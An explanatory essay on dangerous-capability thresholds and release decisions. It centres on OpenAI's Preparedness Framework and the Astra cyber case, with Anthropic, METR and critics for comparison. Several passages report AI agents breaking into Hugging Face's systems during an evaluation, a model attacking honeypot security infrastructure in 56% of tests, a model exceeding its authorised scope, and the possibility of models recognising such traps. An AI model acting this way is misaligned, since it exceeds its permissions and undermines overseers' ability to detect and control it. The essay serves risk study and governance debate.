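# Is an AI model safe to release if it scores below a dangerous-capability threshold?

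## What a capability threshold is and how it decides a release

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test each new one before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with biological or chemical weapons or through cyberattack. They compare the results with a dangerous-capability threshold, or capability threshold, which is a described level of ability at which the developer has promised to add safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice real help towards a known biological weapon. Safeguards limit misuse of the model, and include training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and restricting access. If the developer concludes from tests and judgement that the model has not reached the threshold, the model has a below-threshold result, and the developer can release it with few of these safeguards.

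A below-threshold result describes what a model can do, but developers do not directly measure how much harm will follow from releasing the model.

### Why the line sits on capability

Risk usually means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The most principled rule for releases would limit risk directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold. For example, a threshold might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of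 the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of plant operation, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

AI developers cannot yet do the equivalent calculation. To estimate how far a new model would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack, a company would need to know how many people want to carry one out, how many of them would use the model, at which step they would otherwise have failed, whether the model would get them past that step, and whether the police would reach them first. Tests can provide some evidence of whether the model gets people past a hard step, but developers have nothing like the aviation industry's record of flights and failures for estimating the rest.

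Koessler and colleagues judge current estimates of AI risk to be highly unreliable. They also point out that a company required to show a low risk estimate has an incentive to produce one. Setting a limit also involves deciding how to weigh possible harms against benefits and how much to spend on reducing the harms, which are not technical questions. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set such limits.

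The compute threshold, at the other end, is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) as posing systemic risk, and imposes heavier duties on their providers. A developer can forecast the amount of computation before training starts, and measuring it doesn't require judgement about weapons or attackers. But it is a very imperfect proxy for danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

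Capability tracks risk better than computation does, and developers can evaluate it more easily than risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide what level of risk it will accept. It should then use a model of how harm could come about to work out the capability at which risk would exceed that level, and set the threshold there. From then on, the company should rely mainly on the capability threshold for its decisions.

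They wrote in 2024, when companies seemed to have skipped the first step. Companies had set capability thresholds but no clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, so nobody could say whether the thresholds kept risk acceptably low. A below-threshold result can therefore be correct and still give little assurance of safety if the threshold is in the wrong place. OpenAI, whose rules are the main example below, has since partly set such a limit. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It doesn't say how probable such harm must be to rule out a release.

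### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own rules for severe risks. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, covers three "tracked categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post accompanying this version, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. The definitions for biology and cyber below are shortened and partly reworded.

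| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or, connected to tools and equipment, it completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. |
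| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets automatically, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. | With tools, the model finds and develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention; or it devises and executes novel attack strategies against hardened targets from only a high-level goal. |

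A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI's standard for a novel biological threat is a new agent comparable to the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A agents, which have high mortality and spread easily.

The High level for biology depends on uplift, which is how much using the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, before AI chatbots came into general use, so a new model can count as High even if it is no more helpful than its competitors. Whether today's tools would make a better baseline is disputed. The cyber definitions contain no such date, but OpenAI applies a similar test when it decides which categories to track. It tracks a category only if people could not cause the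 harm at the same scale, or for the same cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.

Under these definitions, a model below High could still help an attacker. Someone with advanced training who wants to make a known pathogen is not a novice, and a known pathogen is not a novel threat. A model could therefore make that person's work easier without reaching High or Critical, as long as it could not also take a novice through the whole process or do the whole job unaided. OpenAI more or less acknowledges this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework sorts models into three tiers, and the upper two largely repeat the High and Critical wording for biology and cyber. The lowest tier, for models short of High, includes those that give "minor uplift" or lower barriers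 for experts, and one of its examples is step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters. In cyber, this tier extends to material technical assistance to active operations that use known methods of attack.

Other large developers use similar levels under different names. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known kinds of weapons and CB-2 covers help with novel ones, which is roughly how OpenAI divides its levels. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it. Google DeepMind uses "critical" for the point at which concern begins, whereas OpenAI uses it for its second level, above High.

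### What OpenAI tests, and on which version of the model

The process applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. It covers every frontier model that the company plans to release externally and any AI agent, even one for internal use, that substantially advances what such systems can do. It also covers any significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions that makes the earlier assessment out of date.

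OpenAI gives two examples of such a change. One is enabling fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. The other is publishing the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can run and alter the model, and no one can recall it, monitor users' accounts or cut off their access.

Before a developer can compare a model with a threshold, it must draw out what the model can do, a process called elicitation. OpenAI says it aims to approximate everything that the attacker it has in mind could extract. Its testers therefore use the most capable settings and the best scaffolds they have. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The testers also use a refusal-free version, which almost never declines a request on safety grounds, because a model that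 declines to answer may still know the answer. Ordinary users do meet refusals, and may try to get round them with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should withhold. If OpenAI intends to publish the weights, its testers should also fine-tune the model, as an outsider could.

Even after all this, the company treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. It says it takes this uncertainty into account but does not say how much allowance it makes.

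### From the first scores to a decision

Testing starts with what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests. They use proxies, tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability because nobody can test the real thing. In biology, the questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to releasing it, and include laboratory troubleshooting. For each test, the company sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold itself.

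The scores go into a Capabilities Report, together with anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior OpenAI staff from several departments. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold or, if the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, that it has not. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as having experts try to get dangerous help from the model, a laboratory study with real materials or an evaluation by an outside organisation. It weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so no score decides the outcome by itself.

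Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra, went through a process of this kind, and the company published much of it. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level in cyber. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI published the results of further testing in *Path to Astra* (2026).

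Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing exploits. This result was not decisive, because the benchmark uses known vulnerabilities and OpenAI was concerned about contamination, which happens when test material gets into a model's training data. The company therefore built a new test set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

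The Critical threshold concerns finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and the evidence closest to that definition came from work led by experts. In a hardened browser, Astra discovered unknown vulnerabilities and chained them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an unprivileged account full control. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

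Astra got the deeper study because it scored high. The Safety Advisory Group may order a deep dive on a low-scoring model, but the framework does not require one, so a below-threshold result can rest on automated tests alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. These evaluations can help rule it out only if a dangerous model would pass them.

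OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decision. The leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees the process and may reverse a decision. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing and its reasons for deploying, with any redactions it thinks necessary. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable evaluators are available.

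### What follows from each verdict

For a model below the High threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend "no further action" under this framework. OpenAI has other safety measures aimed at lesser harms, but it does not have to show that any safeguard would stop a determined attacker. For mass harm, the case for release is that the model could not meaningfully help anyone cause it.

A finding that a model is below High also applies to versions derived from it. If OpenAI fine-tunes, distills or quantizes such a model, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Distillation trains a new model to imitate an existing one, and quantization stores a model's parameters at lower precision so that it takes less computing power to run. This policy is sensible if such changes rarely add dangerous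 ability, and it saves the company from testing dozens of near-copies. However, an error in the first assessment can carry over to later models unnoticed, because they are reassessed only if there is some reason for suspicion.

Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it, and must protect the model against theft. Its staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists how severe harm could occur, matches each possibility to specific measures, gives evidence that those measures work and assesses the residual risk, the risk that remains after testing and safeguards. For malicious users, the company can argue that they will not get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. If a model reaches High in cyber, OpenAI also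 needs protections against the model's own unauthorised actions before deploying it on a large scale inside the company.

At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans a release, because a model that can break into hardened systems by itself is a hazard on the developer's own computers. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. With Astra, the company paused the activities that fell short of new security controls and suspended some training for two weeks, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter conditions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. By then, the company had concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of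 testers.

### The rules now in force

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before the update. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the work as a rewrite of OpenAI's main safety document.

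The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to still apply, alongside the Frontier Governance Framework, as no rewritten version seems to have been published by the end of November 2026. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training runs. Its newsroom page, *Safety*, lists an updated specification of model behaviour and several other documents between 7 October and 9 November, but no new Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

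OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes three stages that a model now passes through: research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and release to the public. Before each advance, the model and its safeguards need a safety review. At the end of the month, the company proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the first of these would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To set common benchmarks, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures a model's general progress and has no particular connection to weapons or cyberattack, so a threshold based on it could supplement the High and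 Critical levels but not replace them.

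## The case for relying on a below-threshold result

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that its models' "own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. It said that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity.

The argument from inability is that a model cannot help anyone do something it cannot do itself. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets a demanding standard for this argument. The developer has to show that the model would be too weak to be dangerous even if the developer published it without any restrictions.

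A model that meets this standard is safer to release than a dangerous model behind a good filter. A filter has to hold every time someone attacks it, and people keep inventing new jailbreaks. Someone who steals the model's weights can run it without the filter. If the model lacks the ability, an attacker who gets past the safeguards gains nothing useful.

Without a below-threshold result, a release can depend heavily on safeguards, as Astra's does. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI backs up these refusals with automated classifiers and account monitoring, so not all of the remaining 8.5% would be successful attacks. But some of these safeguards have to keep working for as long as Astra is available.

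### What the developer has to show

Clymer and colleagues set out the argument in steps. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how users or the model could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted the model. The team then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out any of those plans. The developer fine-tunes the model on the tasks, perhaps using human demonstrations. If the model still fails, the developer has evidence that it can't carry out the plans. OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss in a similar spirit.

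The developer also needs to show that fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the model has, that the model will not gain the ability while it is in use, and that the red team is roughly as good as real users at thinking of ways to cause harm. These claims are much stronger than the claim that the model got a low score. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It warns that such a case might be neither sufficient nor sound, even for near-term systems.

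### Why a low score can count as evidence

Developers can support these claims by testing a version of the model that does not refuse requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that this coding model, released in November 2025, refused every prompt in a set of long questions about making biological weapons. A tester who counted those refusals as wrong answers would have learned nothing about what the model knew. To prevent this mistake, OpenAI's framework calls for testing refusal-free versions with the best available scaffolds.

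Testers can also count refusals as correct answers, which gives a cautious estimate of ability. On a multiple-choice test of the practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77%, just under the experts' consensus score of 80%. It scored higher than the experts when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology, so the scoring method didn't change its safeguards, but it could change them for a model near a threshold.

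The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) went further. It defined the next danger level, ASL-3, to include anything a model could do after improvements, such as fine-tuning, better prompts or added tools, that cost less than 1% of what its training cost. Anthropic thought an attacker could almost certainly remove a model's refusal training for that price, so it based the level on the model's underlying knowledge and abilities and gave no credit for refusals. A model below ASL-3 was supposed to stay below it even after a modest effort to improve it.

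Setting the rule before the results come in also helps guard against motivated reasoning. A company with a finished model and a competitor about to launch has strong reasons to decide that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues list protection against such reasoning among the benefits of risk limits, and capability limits have the same benefit. OpenAI uses an indicative threshold of 36.4% for one test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, which is the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with PhDs. If a model scores 40%, staff can still argue that it is below the High capability level, but they have to explain why the score should not count.

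OpenAI's response to Astra is some evidence that such rules can work. The company announced a pause in some internal work the day after it concluded that the model might be at Critical, without first having to debate whether such a model called for extra precautions. A company can rewrite its own rules, as OpenAI has promised to do, but when the rules are published, outsiders can compare the old version with the new one, which they can't do with a series of private judgements.

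### The cost of treating every model as dangerous

The alternative is to give every new model the full set of safeguards, whatever its score. But safeguards can require extra computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Safety checks also burden users. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task requested through the API, the interface that other companies build their software on, simply stops.

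Security workers are especially likely to run into these limits, because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges that no system can guarantee to prevent all cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive work. Limits that affect defensive work may still be justified for Astra, but the same limits on a model that cannot find serious flaws in defended systems would hinder defenders while protecting almost no one from mass harm.

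Expert time is also scarce. Anthropic's 2023 policy required world-class specialists to attack the safeguards of an ASL-3 model before release, which Anthropic expected to take at least many dozens of hours for each subject. Testing harmless models this way would leave those specialists less time for dangerous ones.

### How a safety buffer works

Relying on a below-threshold result assumes that a model just under the threshold is still some way from being dangerous. Developers try to ensure this with a safety buffer. They set their tests to give a warning at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous, and repeat them often enough that a model in training cannot go from the warning level to the dangerous one between tests.

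In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation that would have been needed to train a model of the same ability without any improvement in training methods.

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should give a warning at 100. In the worst case, the developer tests the model at 99 units, gets no warning and carries on training. The developer next tests it at four times that level, or 396 units. The tests now give a warning, and the developer can stop well short of 600.

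With only a fourfold buffer, the warning level would be 150. A model at 149 units could pass, and the next test would come at 596, just below the danger level of 600. The larger buffer adds a further factor of 1.5, so training can continue safely during the tests. Without any buffer, a model could pass at 599 units and reach almost 2,400 before anyone tested it again.

Fine-tuning and tools can improve a model without a large new training run, so Anthropic also promised to test every three months. If it found that it had underestimated a model already on sale, it planned to stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Because of the buffer, it expected that it would rarely need to withdraw a model altogether.

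The arithmetic works only if the warning comes at a sixth of the dangerous level. Nobody had built an ASL-3 model in 2023, so Anthropic could not check this against a real case. It also acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. The sixfold figure is therefore best understood as a design target.

Anthropic replaced this version of the policy in October 2024 with a second version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which it said reflected the lessons of the first year. Version 3.4, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It is built around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, and it provides for outside review.

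### Models far behind the frontier

The argument from inability is most convincing when the buffer is very large. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers in this position, written by a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A developer using it would consider a model safe to develop and deploy, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, if it met three conditions:

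- The model scores below the best models of early 2024 on general tests such as mathematics, programming and factual questions.
- It scores substantially below both those models and human experts on inexpensive tests related to weapons, cyberattack and AI research.
- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the exact limits blank but gives scores for comparison. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, the average expert scores 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scores 33% and its older GPT-4o scores 20%. A developer following the instructions would choose a limit well below 20%. Even if testers missed much of a model's ability, a model that scored below that limit would probably still be far from expert level.

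The conditions also cover one another's gaps. A model with weak general abilities might still be unusually good at one dangerous task, which the second condition should catch. A model trained on genetic sequences might help someone build a weapon in ways that ordinary question-and-answer tests don't measure, so METR excludes such models from the easy route.

If a model fails any of the conditions, the developer has to test it much more thoroughly. The tests must include the kind of effort an attacker with the model's weights and code might make. The developer repeats the tests for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. If it can't find reasonably strong evidence that a dangerous ability is absent, it must add the safeguards or stop.

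METR's comparison uses a fixed date, early 2024, though only as an example. If a developer promised only to stay "behind the frontier", its standard would loosen each time a competitor released a better model. By September 2026, a model could be well behind Astra and still count as High in cyber. METR cautions that the more demanding half of its template may not be adequate for companies building the most advanced models.

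### Whether progress outruns the buffer

The obvious worry for those companies is how quickly capabilities can rise. Hacking ability is commonly tested with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 27% on these challenges for GPT-5. In November, it reported 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The cyber ratings of OpenAI's models rose soon afterwards.

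| Date | Model | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Below High |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High |
| September 2026 | Astra | Critical |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical |

The scores come from successive models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a new model that OpenAI had trained to work coherently through very long tasks, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI linked the recent gains particularly to models' ability to run longer on their own. The scores therefore don't show that GPT-5 became more dangerous after its release, or that OpenAI was wrong to rate it below High. They also don't show how much of the gain someone could have obtained by improving GPT-5 itself.

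The size of the jump is also hard to interpret. We can't convert a percentage score on a set of challenges into effective compute, so we can't use it to judge whether a sixfold buffer would have been enough. A higher score may not mean a matching rise in danger, either. In SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*, Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, said that attackers' use of AI had not yet exceeded what organisations with good security practices could handle.

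The sequence does show that a below-threshold result for one model is weak evidence about the next. OpenAI started work on safeguards before any model reached High, and would have had very little time if it had waited. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it predicted that its models would cross the High threshold in the near future. In December it began to plan as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* rated the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* records that in February the company applied High safeguards to that model's successor without definitive evidence that it had reached the level. I think a defender of thresholds would want a developer to behave this way near the line, though it also means that OpenAI had stopped requiring proof of danger before acting.

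The move to Critical went less smoothly, as OpenAI had to pause some work on Astra because its security controls were not yet strict enough. A buffer is supposed to give warning before that happens. The delay suggests that OpenAI's buffer at the frontier was too small for the pace of its progress, but it doesn't undermine the earlier below-High results.

Since Astra, OpenAI has had to rely on safeguards to justify releasing its most capable cyber models. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that researchers using the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI initially gave access only to a small group of vetted customers.

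## The case that a below-threshold result cannot carry the decision

To rely on a below-threshold result, a developer needs to know that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Critics argue that testing can only show that nobody found one. Barnett and Thiergart make this case in detail in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. They think tests are worth running, but that developers shouldn't use them as the main way to ensure that a system is safe.

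Critics make four separate claims. A low score shows the minimum a model can do, but the model may be capable of more. The tested model differs from the system people will use. A model can help cause serious harm without reaching the threshold. The company that wants to sell the model also decides whether it has passed. Even perfect tests would not settle how much harm is acceptable below the threshold, and an independent examiner could still miss an ability.

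### What a failed test leaves open

If a model breaks into a test system, the tester knows it can. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but the tester may also have written a poor prompt, allowed too few attempts or left out a useful tool. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do.

One example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data beyond the memory set aside for it. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% over several attempts. These were benchmark exercises, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, but it does show that the first score greatly understated what the model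 could do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. Yet the framework also allows OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to conclude from low automated scores that a model has not reached the High capability threshold. That conclusion is sound only if OpenAI leaves enough margin below the threshold for capabilities its testers missed. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their size.

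In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a MIRI series whose authors speak only for themselves, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' safety frameworks. They make their case partly by adding words they think the companies left out. Where Google DeepMind refers to models that "pose risks", for example, they would write models that "we assess to" pose risks. The wording matters because a company's safeguards come into force when it detects an ability, which may be later than when the model acquires it. If the tests miss the ability, the safeguards do not come into force. Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the chance of such a miss, and none of the five frameworks had a process for doing so.

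They reviewed OpenAI's 2023 rules, which did not yet include the "lower bound" sentence. The 2025 version also commits OpenAI to seeking tests with high recall, which catch most of the models that have reached a threshold, but it does not specify how high the recall should be.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that testers assessing misuse need to find only what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it can do. A testing team with a refusal-free version and the means to fine-tune it can probably get more out of the model than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a state with its own specialists. Such a state might have little use for a model less able than its own staff, though it could still want one that made attacks much cheaper or let it run many more of them. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations missed important kinds of attack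 or failed to draw out a model's full ability.

The testers' advantage also disappears if someone steals the weights, because the thief can fine-tune the model too. A below-threshold result for a closed model therefore depends partly on the developer's computer security. But OpenAI's framework requires its stricter security controls only at High, so a model that tests below High gets weaker protection against the theft that could undermine that result.

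The safety buffer has a similar weakness. It works if a model shows a weaker warning ability well before it acquires the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart see no good reason to count on this order, since one improvement in training or elicitation could produce both abilities at once. If this happened between the tests at 99 and 396 units of effective compute in the earlier example, the first tests would find neither ability and the second would find both. For part of the time between them, the company would have had a dangerous model without knowing it. Thorough testing just before release could still keep such a model from the public, but it could not undo a theft during training or damage the model had already done inside the company.

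### The model in the test and the system in use

Testers examine a model over a few days or weeks, and people may then use it for a year or more, while the developer can add tools and customers can build better scaffolds around it. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that gave a model a browser and other tools, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI's rules call for a new assessment when the company significantly changes how it deploys a model, but a customer who finds a much better way to use one has no duty to report it.

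A model can also learn from material that a user supplies, which AI researchers call in-context learning. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that looks safe in tests because it narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task, yet examples or instructions in a long prompt might supply what it lacks. Even a reliable score has limited meaning. A model that correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set will probably do about as well on other questions drawn from the same set, but a real attacker's problems don't come from that set.

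Capability thresholds also concern what a model can do, not what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. OpenAI tested this tendency after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It gave models the hardest tasks from the cyber evaluation involved in that incident and planted "honeypots", opportunities to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, took these opportunities in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Sol behaved worse even though its cyber capability rating was lower (High, versus Critical for Astra).

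Astra's good result doesn't establish that it is safe, because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a honeypot can reveal misbehaviour but a capable model may recognise the trap. Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI held the model back because of its behaviour in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, and not because of a capability score.

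OpenAI wrote in August that it needed a broader approach than the current Preparedness Framework, and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A below-threshold result was never meant to supply that evidence. It addresses the risk of misaligned behaviour only indirectly, when a model is too weak to do much damage however it behaves.

### Harm on the permitted side of the line

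How much harm a below-threshold model could still do depends partly on what the company counts as severe. OpenAI now uses two definitions.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Death or grave injury of thousands | More than 50 deaths |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | $1 billion of property damage or losses |
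| Scope | Severe harm in the areas OpenAI tracks | A material contribution by the model to a single incident |

A cyberattack on a hospital network that killed 60 people and cost $2 billion would count as catastrophic under the 2026 definition but fall far short of the 2025 one. OpenAI says it set the 2025 bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It wrote the 2026 document to meet legal requirements, and says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because the Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own developing practice.

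The wording for High in biology barely changed between the two documents, although the number of deaths that counts as serious is at least 20 times smaller in the 2026 one. This suggests that OpenAI did not set the capability level the way Koessler and colleagues recommend, by working it out from an amount of harm it was willing to accept. A model could be correctly classified as below High and still pose a risk that the 2026 document counts as serious.

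Some harms also fall outside the thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because its risks did not fit the criteria, which require harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that a company should evaluate risks long before they become problems, and that OpenAI's approach may delay action until it is too late. OpenAI handles persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. The 2026 document includes harmful manipulation, but its assessment of manipulation is still exploratory, so a good result in biology and cyber gives little information about that risk.

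### The company marks its own work

OpenAI writes the thresholds, chooses the tests and appoints the people who interpret them. A High rating can delay a product and raise its running costs. Collman and colleagues argue that companies are under intense pressure to avoid honest risk estimates, which could frighten investors and lead governments to intervene.

Many specialists share the concern. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, though not all answered every question. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set had the second-highest average, 1.54. The highest, 1.56, was for the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and the lowest, −1.43, was for the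 statement that AI companies alone should set them.

Respondents were less opposed to companies checking their own models, which they rated 0.79 on average, compared with 1.28 for checks by accredited third parties. They seem to have wanted outside checks in addition to a company's own.

Reviews of the companies' written rules suggest these checks are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

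A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. But Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised in writing, which may differ from what they do.

Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions OpenAI's rules require and which they only encourage or allow. They concluded, in the words of their title, that "the 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation." The rules require safeguards for models classed as High, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model is High and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

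All this shows that a biased decision could get through, but not that one has. Some of the best-documented decisions near a threshold have gone against the company's short-term commercial interest.
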